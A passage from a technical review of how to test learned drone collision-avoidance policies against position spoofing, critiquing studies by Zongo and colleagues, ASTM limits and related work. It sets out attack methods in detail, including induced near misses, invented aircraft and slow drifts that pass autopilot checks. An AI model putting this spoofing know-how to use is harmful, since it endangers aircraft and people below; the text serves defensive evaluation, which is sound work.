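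The strictest limit, 0.18, applies to intruders that broadcast their position, which is reasonable when the broadcasts are accurate. But ASTM doesn't expect every small drone to check ADS-B reports against an independent source, as long as the operator can satisfy the regulator that skipping the check is acceptable. A drone could therefore meet the limit using data that an attacker can forge.

ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) replaced the 2023 edition in March 2025, so developers should take the limits from the new edition. A further revision already under way, *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements*, proposes to review recent research on risk ratios, including ASSURE's, and to update the requirements if necessary. It is also meant to give guidance on "new probabilistic definitions"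 of loss of well clear and of a stand-in for mid-air collisions. Ratios from future tests may therefore be based on different events from the ratios in the table.

### Checking the limits against human pilots

ASSURE's study, which carries a notice that FAA review is pending, examined whether the limits of 0.30 and 0.50 are reasonable. Its benchmark was two human pilots trying to avoid each other by sight, on the principle that a drone's system shouldn't do worse. In this and an earlier project, researchers flew with 137 pilots and recorded when they spotted another aircraft. In the newer project, pilots saw it 43% of the time overall. The team used the flights to fit a model of visual detection, then simulated encounters in which a pilot turns away between 3 and 12 seconds after seeing the other aircraft.

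ASSURE concluded that the ASTM limits are adequate. The main results table supports this in one sense, because the limits require a drone to do better than most of the simulated pairs of pilots did. Of the 48 combinations of intruder type, delay and turn rate in which both aircraft try to avoid each other, only four had a risk ratio of 0.30 or less, and only three had a loss-of-well-clear ratio of 0.50 or less.

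The study gives much weaker support for the exact values. ASSURE defends them with two selected cases, which have risk ratios of 0.297 and 0.309. In the first, the pilots turn at three times the standard rate, which ASSURE says can be excessive for normal avoidance. The second uses a higher level of pilot attentiveness than the recommended estimate. With the recommended estimate, a standard-rate turn and a 12-second delay, the risk ratio for two Cessnas is 0.584.

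The sample behind the table may also be smaller than it appears. ASSURE attributes the results to a set of 10,000 encounters, with 2,709 NMACs when no one takes avoiding action. But every risk ratio in the table is, after rounding, a multiple of 1/320. That fits the team's smaller set of 100 encounters, which had 32 NMACs and was run ten times, giving a denominator of 320. If the table does come from that set, small differences between its entries mean little. The study also provides no evidence about false broadcasts, because the pilots were looking out of the window.

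### Three comparisons under attack

The usual risk ratio compares the risk with a collision avoidance system to the risk without one. Spoofing adds a second variable, whether the sensors are under attack, and a defence adds a third, whether it is in use. Three comparisons are then useful, all scored on the agents' true positions.

Comparing the attacked policy with the same policy on clean data measures the damage the attack does. In Zongo and Wei's results, the undefended policy goes from 0.02 to 0.67 NMACs per episode, about 34 times as many. This ratio is unstable because good policies have few NMACs on clean data. The 0.02 comes from two NMACs in 100 episodes, and the ratio would have been 67 if there had been one and 22 if there had been three. The difference, 0.65 extra NMACs per episode or about 72 per 1,000 flight hours, is more stable and should appear beside the ratio.

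Comparing the defended and undefended policies under the same attack measures the benefit of the defence. At full attack strength, Zongo and Wei's defence reduces the near-miss count from 0.67 to 0.08, a ratio of 0.12. On clean data it raises the count from 0.02 to 0.08, so the comparison also needs a clean run.

Neither comparison can show whether the drones would be safer with no avoidance at all. That requires comparing the attacked policy with drones that hold their cruise speed and ignore each other. In this invented example, the policy has the same results in two airspaces that would have had different numbers of NMACs without it.

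| | First airspace | Second airspace |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs with no avoidance | 100 | 400 |
| Policy on clean data | 5 | 5 |
| Policy under attack | 150 | 150 |
| Defended policy under attack | 120 | 120 |
| Attacked against clean | 30 | 30 |
| Defended against undefended | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Attacked against no avoidance | 1.50 | 0.38 |

Under attack, the policy is worse than no controller in the first airspace, and so is the defended version, with a ratio of 1.20. In the second airspace, the attacked policy still prevents most NMACs. A report with only the first two ratios would show the defence as a 20% improvement in both airspaces.

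An attack can produce this result by inducing NMACs. Suppose drone A is 250 m from a right-angled crossing and drone C is 420 m from it on the other route, both flying at 20 m/s. If neither reacts, they pass a safe 120 m apart. An attacker then shifts the reported position of a third drone so that it seems to be in A's way, and A slows down. One slow-down command reduces the distance at which A and C pass to 87 m, and a second reduces it to 52 m. C could prevent this by slowing down as well, unless the attack also hides A from C. Without avoidance, A would have ignored the false position and passed C at 120 m.

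Neither Zongo and Wei nor Zongo and colleagues report a run without avoidance, but a rough estimate of its NMAC count is possible. In the airspace that Zongo and colleagues describe, two routes cross and later merge, and drones enter each route at least 30 seconds apart. The estimate assumes 65 drones split evenly between the routes, a constant speed of 20 m/s and a right-angled crossing. Two drones then have an NMAC at the crossing if they reach it within about 7 seconds of each other, and another after the merge if they are less than 5 seconds apart. Each drone on one route therefore has a window of about 14 seconds at the crossing and 10 seconds at the merge in which a drone from the other route causes an NMAC. The total is about 13 NMACs per episode if one drone enters each route every minute, and about 26 if one enters every 30 seconds.

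Zongo and colleagues' nominal policy, trained only on accurate data, had about 18 NMACs per episode when the attacker falsified 95% of observations. If each breach counts once, that is worse than no avoidance at the lower density but better at the higher one, and we can't tell from the published figures which density applies. The 0.67 NMACs in Zongo and Wei's study are easier to interpret. Traffic without avoidance would have so few only if each route carried about one drone every 19 minutes, so their policy probably still helped under the strongest attack.

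Running the drones without avoidance would replace these guesses with a measurement, and it would take little work because it needs no training. The run must include the attack if deceived drones can leave their routes, because false positions would then endanger even drones that ignore their neighbours. In both studies the drones stay on their routes, so one run would be enough for every attack strength.

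## Specifying the spoofing attack

A near-miss rate under spoofing depends as much on the attack as on the policy. The March 2026 study by Zongo and colleagues and the July 2026 study by Zongo and Wei both allow position errors of up to 60 m and use R for the strength of the attack. But the same R describes different attacks in the two studies, so their results at equal R are not directly comparable. At R = 0.35, drones in the March study receive a badly wrong traffic picture about a third of the time, while drones in the July study receive a mildly wrong one all the time.

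To make a test repeatable, an evaluator has to state:

- whose data are false
- which quantities are false, such as position, speed or heading
- how large each error can be, and in which direction the attacker pushes it
- when the errors start, how long they last and how quickly they change
- what the attacker knows about the traffic and the policy
- which plausibility checks the false data must pass

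### What the false data describe

Authenticating a drone's broadcasts doesn't help if an attacker deceives its satellite receiver, because the drone would attach valid proof of identity to a false position. *TBRD* (Veara, Moy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for drones to prove that a Remote ID message comes from a registered aircraft, and it explicitly leaves deceived receivers out of its threat model.

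Authentication is more useful when the receivers work and only a broadcast is false. Webb and colleagues simulate one aircraft that broadcasts a false position among 4 to 16 honest drones. It flies in a straight line, adds a constant offset to its broadcast position and does not try to avoid the others. Its identity is genuine, so the traffic picture shows the correct number of aircraft, with only this one in the wrong place.

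An attacker can also broadcast messages for aircraft that don't exist. Veara and colleagues simulated four drones that flew from the corners of a 40 m square to the opposite corners, using a hand-written avoidance rule called ORCA. Five invented drones in their way changed the paths of all four real ones. No real drones collided, so counting collisions would not have shown the attack's effect.

Invented aircraft could do more harm to a learned policy with a limited number of inputs. If the policy in Zongo and colleagues' study fills its five intruder rows with the nearest drones, five invented drones closer than any real one would push all the real ones out of the observation. Neither formal model in the next part covers this, because both only change the numbers in existing rows, without adding or removing aircraft.

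For attacks on cameras and lidar, the evaluator should state how often the sensor misses a real object or reports a false one, at what distance and for how many frames in a row. A limit in metres means little when a printed patch hides an aircraft from a camera or a false echo makes a lidar detect an object in empty air. The effect can outlast the false input. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that disturbs only a few camera frames but causes a long-lasting failure in the software that tracks objects from frame to frame.

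### Two meanings of R

Zongo and colleagues use a replacement model, in which the drone receives a false traffic state instead of the true one with probability R at each one-second step. The limits κ on how far the false state can differ from the true one are 60 m for each position coordinate, 2 m/s for speed and 5 degrees for heading. They give no limit for the other two numbers in each row, the distance to the destination and the previous action. An evaluator who repeats the test must decide whether to change the distance to match the false position, since leaving it unchanged would make the row inconsistent.

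Zongo and Wei use a blending model:

o = (1 − R)s + Rξ

Here s is the true state, o is what the drone observes, and ξ is a false state within κ of the true one. Subtracting s from both sides gives

o − s = R(ξ − s)

so no error can exceed Rκ. At R = 0.35, for example, each position coordinate can be wrong by up to 21 m. Zongo and Wei keep the limits for position and speed but assume that headings are correct.

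| Attack strength | Replacement | Blending |
|---|---|---|
| R = 0 | Always accurate | Always accurate |
| R = 0.35 | 35% of observations wrong by up to 60 m, the rest accurate | Every observation wrong by up to 21 m |
| R = 1 | Every observation wrong by up to 60 m | Every observation wrong by up to 60 m |

If the attacker always uses the full limit, the average size of the error is 21 m in both models at R = 0.35, but a policy can respond to the two attacks very differently. The 21 m error from blending may be too small to change any decision, in which case the attack has no effect. A 60 m error from replacement may change a decision, but the drone usually receives accurate data a second or two later and can correct it.

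### What a 60 m error does to a separation

The effect of position errors depends on how the two drones' errors compare. Suppose drone B is 200 m east of drone A, and the attacker can shift each drone's reported position by up to 60 m east or west.

| Shift of A | Shift of B | Apparent separation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m east | 60 m east | 200 m |
| None | 60 m east | 260 m |
| 60 m west | 60 m east | 320 m |
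| 60 m east | 60 m west | 80 m |

An equal shift leaves the separation between A and B unchanged, so they can still avoid each other, but their computed distances to a building, or to a third drone whose receiver works properly, would be wrong. Opposite shifts misstate the separation by 120 m, twice the limit for a single drone. A safe separation of 200 m could then look like an NMAC at 80 m, and a real NMAC at 80 m could look like a safe 200 m.

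Because κ limits each coordinate separately, the attacker can shift a drone's position 60 m north and 60 m east, for a total error of 85 m. Opposite errors for two drones can produce an error of 170 m in their relative position. A report that gives only "a 60 m error" should therefore specify whether the limit applies to each coordinate or to the whole displacement.

The attacker also can't misstate every separation by the maximum at once. If A flies between B ahead and C behind, shifting A backwards makes B look further away but C look closer. The attacker can compensate by shifting C backwards too, which adds 120 m to the apparent distance to B and none to C.

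### The closed-form perturbation

Infinitely many false states lie within the limits κ, and searching them at every training step would be slow. Zongo and colleagues avoid the search with a formula that needs only one calculation. It starts from the value function V(S), the total future reward expected under the policy from traffic state S, with later rewards discounted. Since the rewards are mostly penalties for proximity, a low value means that the traffic is dangerous.

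The attacker wants to choose the false state Ξ that minimises the training objective

r + γ[(1 − R)V(S) + R V(Ξ)]

where r is the reward for the current step and γ is the discount factor. Only the last term depends on Ξ, so the problem reduces to minimising V(Ξ) while every element of Ξ stays within its limit.

Let δ = Ξ − S be the list of errors, and let gᵢ be the slope of V with respect to the i-th number in S. For small errors, a straight-line approximation gives

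V(S + δ) ≈ V(S) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

Each error appears in only one term, so the attacker can choose them one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the lowest possible value of gᵢδᵢ comes from the largest negative error, −κᵢ. If gᵢ is negative, it comes from +κᵢ. In both cases δᵢ = −κᵢ sign(gᵢ), and the false state is

Ξ* = S − κ ⊙ sign(∇V(S))

where ∇V is the list of all the slopes and ⊙ means that each limit is multiplied by its own sign. Every number with a nonzero slope moves by its full limit. The estimated value of the false state is V(S) − Σκᵢ|gᵢ|.

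The approximation ignores any change in the slopes between S and Ξ. If the slopes change at a rate of at most L, the standard bound on the remainder gives

|min V(Ξ) − (V(S) − Σκᵢ|gᵢ|)| ≤ (L/2)‖κ‖²

where ‖κ‖² is the sum of the squared limits. Doubling all the limits therefore quadruples the largest possible error, which is what Zongo and colleagues mean when they call the formula accurate to second order.

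This guarantee is weak for errors of 60 m. An observation has six rows with two position coordinates each, so the positions alone contribute 12 × 60² = 43,200 to ‖κ‖², and the bound is about 21,600 × L. The bound is below 1, the penalty for one second of NMAC, only if L is less than 0.00005 per square metre. The value is unlikely to be that smooth, because the reward drops abruptly at 100 m.

The formula can overshoot. Suppose V depended only on the current distance between A and B, with B 200 m east and 5 m north of A, and the attacker wanted them to look as close as possible. The exact solution moves each drone's apparent position 60 m towards the other along the east-west axis and closes the 5 m north-south gap. This gives an apparent separation of 80 m, which is an NMAC. The formula makes the same east-west shift but also moves each drone the full 60 m along the north-south axis, which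 places B 80 m east and 115 m south of A. The apparent separation is then 140 m, too far for an NMAC.

Zongo and colleagues point out another problem, that no finite L exists at some points of their critic, the part of the network that estimates V. They describe the critic as piecewise affine, meaning that it consists of flat pieces joined at edges, where the slopes jump. They replace the bound with G‖κ‖, where G is the largest change in the slopes anywhere within the limits. If all the permitted false states lie on one flat piece, G is zero and the formula is exact. But their network also contains an attention layer, which is normally curved, so the formula is probably only approximate even then.

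The formula also produces false states that a single faulty receiver couldn't cause. Zongo and colleagues motivate their work with errors that share a common source, but their limits treat every row separately. When danger depends on relative position, the slopes for A's position and B's position have opposite signs, so the formula tends to shift the two drones' reported positions in opposite directions. It also calculates a separate false state for each observer. B might appear 60 m too far east to A and 60 m too far west to C, although a drone with a deceived receiver would broadcast the same wrong position to both. The resulting test is harsh, but it is closer to an attack that rewrites each drone's incoming data than to one that deceives satellite receivers.

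### Inventing danger and hiding it

The two studies also bias the observations in opposite directions. Because Zongo and colleagues minimise the value of the observed state, their attack tends to make the situation look dangerous to the policy, with intruders appearing closer than they are. Zongo and Wei instead assume an attacker who hides danger by making aircraft appear farther apart than they are and making approaching aircraft seem to move apart. They describe this attacker in words and give no formula for ξ.

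Under these limits, false speeds do little to hide an approaching drone. Two drones that meet head-on at 20 m/s each close at 40 m/s. Changing each reported speed by 2 m/s can lower the apparent closing speed only to 36 m/s, which still looks like a fast approach. Speed errors alone can reverse the apparent motion only when the drones close at less than 4 m/s, for example when one slowly catches up with another on the same route. In faster encounters, the attacker has to rely on false positions.

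Neither attack directly targets real safety. The drone flies in the true state S but chooses its action from the false state Ξ, so its expected future reward is

Σ π(a | Ξ) Q(S, a)

The sum runs over the policy's three actions. π(a | Ξ) is the probability that the policy chooses action a when it observes Ξ, and Q(S, a) is the future reward if the drone takes that action in the real traffic. An attacker who wanted to do the most damage with one false observation would minimise this sum. Zongo and colleagues use the same quantity to estimate how much damage a false observation can do, but their attack minimises V(Ξ), the value the traffic would have if the false observation were true. V(Ξ) does not account for the real traffic or the action the policy will choose.

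An example with one crossing shows the difference. Drones A and B are flying at 20 m/s toward a right-angled crossing, with A 345 m away from it and B 260 m away. If neither reacts, A crosses behind B and they come within 60 m of each other. Suppose B holds its speed and the attacker falsifies only A's observation, shifting each drone's reported position by up to 60 m along that drone's route.

| What A observes | Likely response of A | True passing distance |
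|---|---|---|
| The truth: a pass at 60 m, with B ahead | Slows down twice | 120 m |
| Danger hidden: a pass at 145 m, with B ahead | Holds speed | 60 m |
| Danger exaggerated: a pass at 18 m, with B ahead | Slows down twice | 120 m |
| Danger exaggerated and order reversed: a pass at 25 m, with A ahead | Speeds up twice | 13 m |

These responses are assumptions about a reasonable policy, and a trained network may act differently. If they are right, exaggerating the danger does no harm as long as A still believes it is behind, because slowing down is the correct response anyway. Hiding the danger causes an NMAC under the 100 m definition. The most harmful spoof shows A a conflict but makes it believe it is in front, so it speeds up towards B.

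The ranking changes in other traffic. When two drones would pass safely without reacting, hiding them from each other changes little, but a false alarm can induce an NMAC. Evaluators should therefore test both hiding drones and raising false alarms. An attack chosen one step at a time can also miss the worst sequence, which may leave a drone alone at first and deceive it when it no longer has time to recover. If evaluators can run the policy in a simulator, they should also add an attack that minimises the true reward or directly maximises NMACs.

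### Random errors and slow drift

In the replacement model, each second's observation is false with probability R, independently of earlier ones, so long runs of false observations are rare at moderate R. At R = 0.35, the probability of five false observations in a row is about 0.5%. During an 18-second approach to a crossing, a drone would receive about 12 accurate observations on average, each giving it a chance to notice the conflict and act. Even at R = 0.95, the probability that all 18 observations are false is about 40%.

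These errors are also easy to notice. When the formula shifts a drone's position 60 m along both axes, the drone appears to jump 85 m. Combined with its real movement of 20 m, this implies a speed of between 65 and 105 m/s, well above the 36 m/s the simulated drones can reach. A receiver that compared each position with the previous one could reject most of the false data.

Real attacks on satellite navigation usually look different. Zongo and colleagues explain that an attacker can begin with a signal that matches the true position, then move the reported position away slowly enough to keep the motion plausible. They say their model doesn't cover an attacker who keeps shifting the position in the same direction over many steps, and they expect the advantage of their robust training to shrink as the attack becomes more persistent.

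The drone's own checks limit how fast such a drift can be. Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, tested this limit in a simulation of PX4, a widely used autopilot. PX4 predicts the next position from its other sensors and ignores a satellite reading that differs too much from the prediction. It accepted a drift of about 1 m/s. In a separate simulation, they applied the same drift to a learned policy steering one drone past an obstacle. The drone hit the obstacle both when its target was directly behind the obstacle and when the target was 30 m to the side. They show individual flights and don't report how often the attack succeeds.

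At 1 m/s, an error needs a minute to reach 60 m, during which a delivery drone covers 1.2 km. A drift that starts when two drones first detect each other would reach only 18 m or so before they meet. If it starts several minutes earlier, the full error is in place before the encounter begins, and the policy may never receive an accurate observation. The start time is therefore as important as the size. A simple model for a test is

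e(t) = min(κ, ρ(t − t₀)) u for t ≥ t₀

where e is the position error, κ its maximum length, ρ the drift rate, t₀ the start time and u a fixed direction. Setting ρ very high turns it into a constant offset like the one in Webb and colleagues' study.

The blending model lies in between. Its errors occur at every step, so the drone never receives an accurate position. But an attacker who always pushes A and B apart must reverse the direction of the push after they pass each other. At R = 1, the reported positions could then jump by 120 m in one second. Zongo and Wei's model does not limit such jumps.

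### What the attacker needs to know

An attack is white-box if the attacker has the model itself and black-box otherwise. The closed-form perturbation is white-box because calculating it requires the critic's internal parameters, along with the true positions of all nearby drones. Only the policy chooses actions in flight, so an operator could keep the critic off the aircraft. An attacker who stole one drone might then learn the whole fleet's policy but not the exact slopes used in the formula.

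The choice of critic also matters. During training, Zongo and colleagues calculate all perturbations from the nominal policy's critic, which they trained on accurate data and then froze. They don't say which critic they used in the final tests. If they used the frozen one, the robust policy faced an attack designed for the nominal policy. A stricter test would calculate the perturbation separately for each policy.

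Other attacks need no access to the policy. A constant offset requires only a transmitter, and pushing two reported positions apart requires only knowing where the drones are. Veara and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the planned mission and so can make the invented drones appear in the right place. Jung and colleagues compare two levels of knowledge. In the first, the attacker knows the policy, the drone's position and what its camera sees, and tries every possible false position until one makes the policy steer towards the obstacle. In the second, the attacker knows only the drone's position and uses the slow drift. Both attacks caused collisions, but a fixed obstacle is easy to hit because it never moves out of the way, as another drone might.

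White-box attacks dominate research on cameras, making up 20 of the 29 attacks on camera perception that Li and colleagues list. Li and colleagues also distinguish digital attacks, which change the image data, from physical attacks, which change the scene in front of the camera. Fourteen of the 29 are physical. A digital attack shows a weakness in the network, but an attacker needs access to the image data inside the vehicle to carry it out.

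Finding out whether a white-box attack or a simpler one is worse for a given policy requires testing both. A white-box attack would do at least as much damage as a simpler one if it minimised real safety. The closed-form perturbation doesn't, so a constant offset that needs no knowledge of the policy could cause more NMACs.

*Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to specify these assumptions, although it studies taxi routing rather than collision avoidance. The attackers know how the assignment works. They can misreport their positions, coordinate with each other and ignore their assigned passengers, but they can't create extra identities. Each false position must lie within a set distance of the true one, because larger errors are easier to detect. Larger errors also give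 the attackers more influence over the assignments, so an evaluator can measure both effects by varying the distance limit.

### Which checks the attack must pass

False data affect a policy only if the drone accepts them. Ghazanfari and colleagues list checks for each type of sensor. A receiver can check for invented aircraft by testing whether the reported path is physically possible, or several receivers can locate the transmitter by comparing when its signal arrives. The drone can check for false lidar echoes by comparing several sensors and accepting the majority reading. It can check for an aircraft hidden from a camera by testing whether the lidar detects something where the camera shows empty air.

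Webb and colleagues check a drone's claimed position against its signal strength, which falls with distance. If a drone claims to be 300 m away but is really at 150 m, its signal is four times as strong as expected. The check is much less sensitive to small errors. If a drone at 400 m claims to be at 460 m, the difference is only about 30%, and reflections from buildings, which they leave out of their simulation, could easily hide it. They also didn't measure how often the check would catch the attacker, because they triggered the alarm artificially five seconds into every run to study what happens afterwards.

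In the authentication scheme of Veara and colleagues, a receiver can't verify a message until the sender reveals the matching key one second later. In that second, two drones flying toward each other, each at 20 m/s, get 40 m closer. A test of such a scheme should specify whether the policy acts on unverified messages or waits for the key.

The table compares the attacks on these points.

| Study | False data | Size and timing | What the attacker knows | Checks the data must pass |
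|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zongo and colleagues | All rows of the observation | Up to 60 m per coordinate, with probability R each second | The critic and the true traffic | None |
| Zongo and Wei | Positions and speeds | Up to R × 60 m per coordinate, every second | The true traffic | None |
| Webb and colleagues | One aircraft's broadcast position | Constant offset | Nothing about the policy | None before the artificial alarm |
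| Veara and colleagues, without authentication | Five invented drones | Placed in the drones' way | The planned mission | None |
| Jung and colleagues, limited attacker | The drone's own position | Drift of about 1 m/s | The drone's true position | The autopilot's check on satellite readings |
| Francos and colleagues | The attackers' own reported positions | Up to a set distance | The routing method and the fleet | A monitor that removes suspicious vehicles |

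Neither study of a learned multi-drone policy in the table requires the false data to pass a check, so the attacks in both may include errors that a simple filter would remove and omit slow errors that would get through. To reduce this problem without building a complete detector, an evaluator could limit the change in position error to 1 m per second for a slow drift, or to whatever the drone's autopilot accepts, and give every observer the same false position for a given drone. Running the test with and without these two restrictions shows how much of the measured danger comes from errors that a real drone would probably reject.

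## Measuring how safety falls as the attack grows

An evaluator repeats the test with increasingly strong attacks and plots near misses against attack strength, because a test at one strength can't show how close a policy is to failing.

### The attack-strength curve

Only the attack's strength should change from one point on the curve to the next. The policy, routes and departure times stay the same, which is easy to arrange in a simulator by reusing the same random seeds at every strength. Each episode then has a counterpart at every other strength. The drones' encounters will still differ between counterparts, but that difference is part of the attack's effect.

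The usual graphs show NMACs per episode and the average of each episode's minimum separation. While the NMAC count is still close to zero, the average separation may already be shrinking, say from 300 m to 200 m. Once nearly every episode contains an NMAC, only the count is informative, because the minimum separation is almost always below 100 m and hardly differs between an episode with 2 NMACs and one with 18.

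Four numbers summarise the NMAC curve N(R), where R is the attack strength:

- clean performance, N(0)
- the onset, which is the lowest tested strength at which N exceeds a limit chosen in advance, such as 0.1 NMACs per episode
- the slope beyond the onset, in extra NMACs per episode for each 0.1 increase in R
- the worst point, which is the highest N at any strength tested

The worst point may not be at the strongest attack, because an error large enough to hide one neighbour can make another look dangerously close. An average over all strengths is less useful because it weights every value of R equally, although nobody knows how often each would occur.

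### Training on false observations

The March 2026 study by Zongo and colleagues has the clearest example of such a curve. They simulated their crossing and merging routes in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator, with drones modelled on Amazon's MK30. R is the probability that a drone receives a false traffic picture in a given second.

Training has two phases. In the first, the researchers train a network on accurate observations using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that limits how much each update can change the policy. This produces the nominal policy, and they freeze a copy as a "teacher". In the second phase, they train another network. At each step, the simulator calculates a false observation from the teacher's estimate of danger and passes it to the network with probability R, which takes values of 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.5. Because the teacher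 is frozen, the attack keeps targeting the same weaknesses even as the policy changes.

Two extra penalties shape this second phase. Both use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of action probabilities, p, differs from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

The invariance penalty compares the robust policy's probabilities on the true and the false observation, which encourages it to act the same way on both. The anchoring penalty compares the robust policy's probabilities with the teacher's on accurate observations, so that the robust policy keeps its ability to avoid other drones. Each penalty is zero when the two sets of probabilities it compares are identical.

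### What the curves show

Zongo and colleagues averaged 100 episodes for each setting. The slopes below are calculated from their figures and treat "near zero" as zero.

| | Nominal policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs without an attack | Near zero | Near zero |
| NMACs stay near zero up to | R ≈ 0.25 | R ≈ 0.35 |
| NMACs per episode at R = 0.95 | About 18 | About 5 |
| Average increase per 0.1 of R between these points | About 2.6 | About 0.8 |

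Robust training moved the point where NMACs begin to rise only from one false observation in four to about one in three, but it cut the slope of that rise by roughly two-thirds. The robust policy also kept larger minimum separations at every attack strength. Its NMACs still begin to rise at R ≈ 0.35, even though it was trained on attacks up to R = 0.5.

"Near zero" is too loose a description to establish R = 0.35 as a safe limit. On a poster of the study by Zongo and colleagues, the NMAC axis runs from 0 to 20, so a rate of 0.1 per episode would be only 0.5% of the way up. If an episode has about 65 flights, as in the July study by Zongo and Wei, that rate means 11 NMACs per 1,000 flight hours, about five times the rate of the July study's undefended policy without an attack.

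The limit of 35% also doesn't correspond to the "success rates of 5–40%" that Zongo and colleagues cite for GPS spoofing in field trials, because a success rate is measured over attempts and R over seconds. An attacker who takes over a receiver can falsify every observation that follows, which puts R closer to 1 while the attack lasts.

The March and July studies report very different NMAC counts near the top of the attack scale, although both attacks falsify nearly every observation there by up to 60 m. In the July study, Zongo and Wei tested 21 strengths from 0 to 1, and their undefended policy reached only 0.67 NMACs per episode at R = 1. The nominal policy in the March study had about 27 times as many at R = 0.95. The March attack exaggerates danger and falsifies headings, while the July attack hides danger and doesn't change headings. Traffic density and the rule for counting NMACs may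 differ too. The published results don't show which of these differences matters most, so the two curves shouldn't be plotted on the same graph.

Zongo and colleagues removed each penalty in turn to find out what it contributes. Without anchoring, NMACs were high even at R = 0, probably because a network can satisfy the invariance penalty by ignoring its observations, which leaves it unable to avoid other aircraft. Without invariance, the policy did well under weak attacks but got much worse beyond R ≈ 0.5. The invariance penalty therefore seems to matter most under attacks stronger than those for which the researchers claim near-zero NMACs. They didn't report results for a policy trained with neither penalty, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of the false training data.

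The paper lists other limits. It compares the robust policy only with the nominal one, so the results show that training on false data helps, but not that the paper's formula works better than adding random noise. The simulator has no delayed or lost broadcasts. A near miss involves two drones, and the training signal can't separate their contributions.

The most serious limitation is that each second's observation is false or accurate independently of the last, whereas real spoofing tends to persist. For example, *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (Panda and Guo, 2025) models a slow drift.

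An evaluator can test the effect of persistence separately by keeping 35% of observations false but grouping them into longer runs. With independent draws, a run of false observations lasts 1.5 seconds on average, and the chance that all 18 observations in an 18-second approach are false is about six in a billion. If run lengths are random but average 20 seconds for false observations and 37 seconds for accurate ones, that chance rises to about 15%. A second curve, plotted against average run length, would show how quickly the advantage of robust training disappears.

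### Checking the theoretical bound

Zongo and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on how much expected reward an attack can cost. Let V(S) be the policy's expected future reward from traffic state S with accurate observations, and V_rob(S) the study's "robust value", which is meant to account for the attack. B is a limit on the average KL divergence between the policy's action probabilities on true and false observations. Qmax is a limit on the size of the expected future reward in any state, whatever action the drone takes next. The study's Corollary 2 states that

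E[V(S) − V_rob(S)] ≤ (γR / (1 − γ)) × Qmax × √(2B)

where γ is the discount factor, 0.99 in the experiments. At R = 0.35, the fraction is 0.99 × 0.35 / 0.01 = 34.65.

Two values between −Qmax and Qmax cannot differ by more than 2Qmax. The bound is therefore informative only if 34.65 × √(2B) is below 2, which requires B to be below about 0.0017. At that level, a false observation can shift the probability of any action by only about 3 percentage points on average, for example from 50% to 47% for slowing down. In this study the threshold is about 0.0004, because the rewards are never positive, which halves the possible range. The study reports no measured value of B, and the invariance penalty discourages a large B but does not cap it.

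A more basic problem is that the corollary doesn't follow from the study's own definition of the robust value:

V_rob(S) = E[r + γ((1 − R)V(S′) + R min V(Ξ))]

Here r is the reward for the current step, S′ is the next true state, and the minimum is over all false states Ξ that the attacker may choose. Since V(S) = E[r + γV(S′)], subtracting gives

V(S) − V_rob(S) = γR × E[V(S′) − min V(Ξ)]

This difference depends on how bad the false traffic would be if it were real. It leaves out the policy's reaction to the false observation, which is the only thing B measures.

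A policy that ignores its observations and always holds its speed shows the contradiction. Its action probabilities never change, so B = 0 and the corollary implies that V_rob can't be lower than V on average. If two drones using this policy fly 200 m apart along the same long route at the same speed, each loses 0.06 points per second under the study's reward, so V is about −6. An attacker can make them appear 80 m apart while they remain safely 200 m apart. At a true separation of 80 m, each would lose 1.084 points per second and the value would be about −108. At R = 0.35, V_rob is then at most about −41, which is at least 35 points below V, although B = 0 means it shouldn't be lower on average.

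The proof adds up the losses from wrong actions at each later step. This reasoning suits a different quantity, the reward the policy collects in the true traffic while acting on false observations. The bound can hold for that quantity if B covers the traffic that arises under attack and the neighbours behave as they would without an attack. The second condition fails when the attack deceives all the drones at once.

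Even a corrected bound would limit only the loss of reward, which doesn't measure how many NMACs occur. In this study, one second just inside 100 m of another drone lowers the reward by 1.08 points, the same as 18 seconds at 200 m. The same loss could therefore come from an NMAC or from flying harmlessly behind another drone for a long time.

The limit on lost reward is far too loose to limit NMACs in practice, although a tight enough one would, because each second of NMAC reduces the reward by at least one point. Five intruders at very close range reduce the reward by about 5.5 points per second, so a safe choice for Qmax is about 550. To guarantee an expected loss of less than one point at R = 0.35, B would then have to be below about 1.4 billionths. A small B also doesn't prove that a policy is safe. A policy that ignores its observations has B = 0, but it would have as many NMACs as drones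 with no avoidance system.

### One learned drone among moving obstacles

In both studies by Zongo and his co-authors, every drone runs the learned policy. Researchers at Cranfield University have studied related attacks, but their two 2025 papers on robust training use only one drone with a learned policy, flying among obstacles that follow set paths and don't react to it. These experiments therefore can't show whether two deceived drones make matters worse for each other.

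The training method comes from earlier work. Panda and Guo (2024), in *Action robust reinforcement learning for air mobility deconfliction against conflict induced spoofing*, examined spoofing designed to cause conflicts, first against conventional geometric navigation and then against learned policies. In action-robust training, an adversary controls part of each action:

action = (1 − α) × drone's choice + α × adversary's choice

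The adversary changes the drone's actions, and the drone learns to stay safe despite the interference. Panda and Guo reported more conflict-free paths and fewer conflicts on average than with existing reinforcement learning methods.

In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) trained several of these policies, each with a different value of α, and switched between them during flight. Their software estimates how well each policy resists the current attack, draws a random value from each estimate and uses the policy with the highest draw. It gives older evidence less weight, so its choice can change as the attack changes. They trained with one obstacle, tested with four, and reported shorter paths and a higher share of conflict-free flights than with earlier robust methods.

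They also describe the system as "antifragile", meaning that its expected reward improves over time under stronger or unfamiliar attacks. They argue that a lower limit on the reward rises as the software finds the best available policy, and conclude that the reward itself rises. This doesn't follow, because the reward can fall while staying above a rising limit. Attack-strength curves measured before and after the software adapts would test the claim better.

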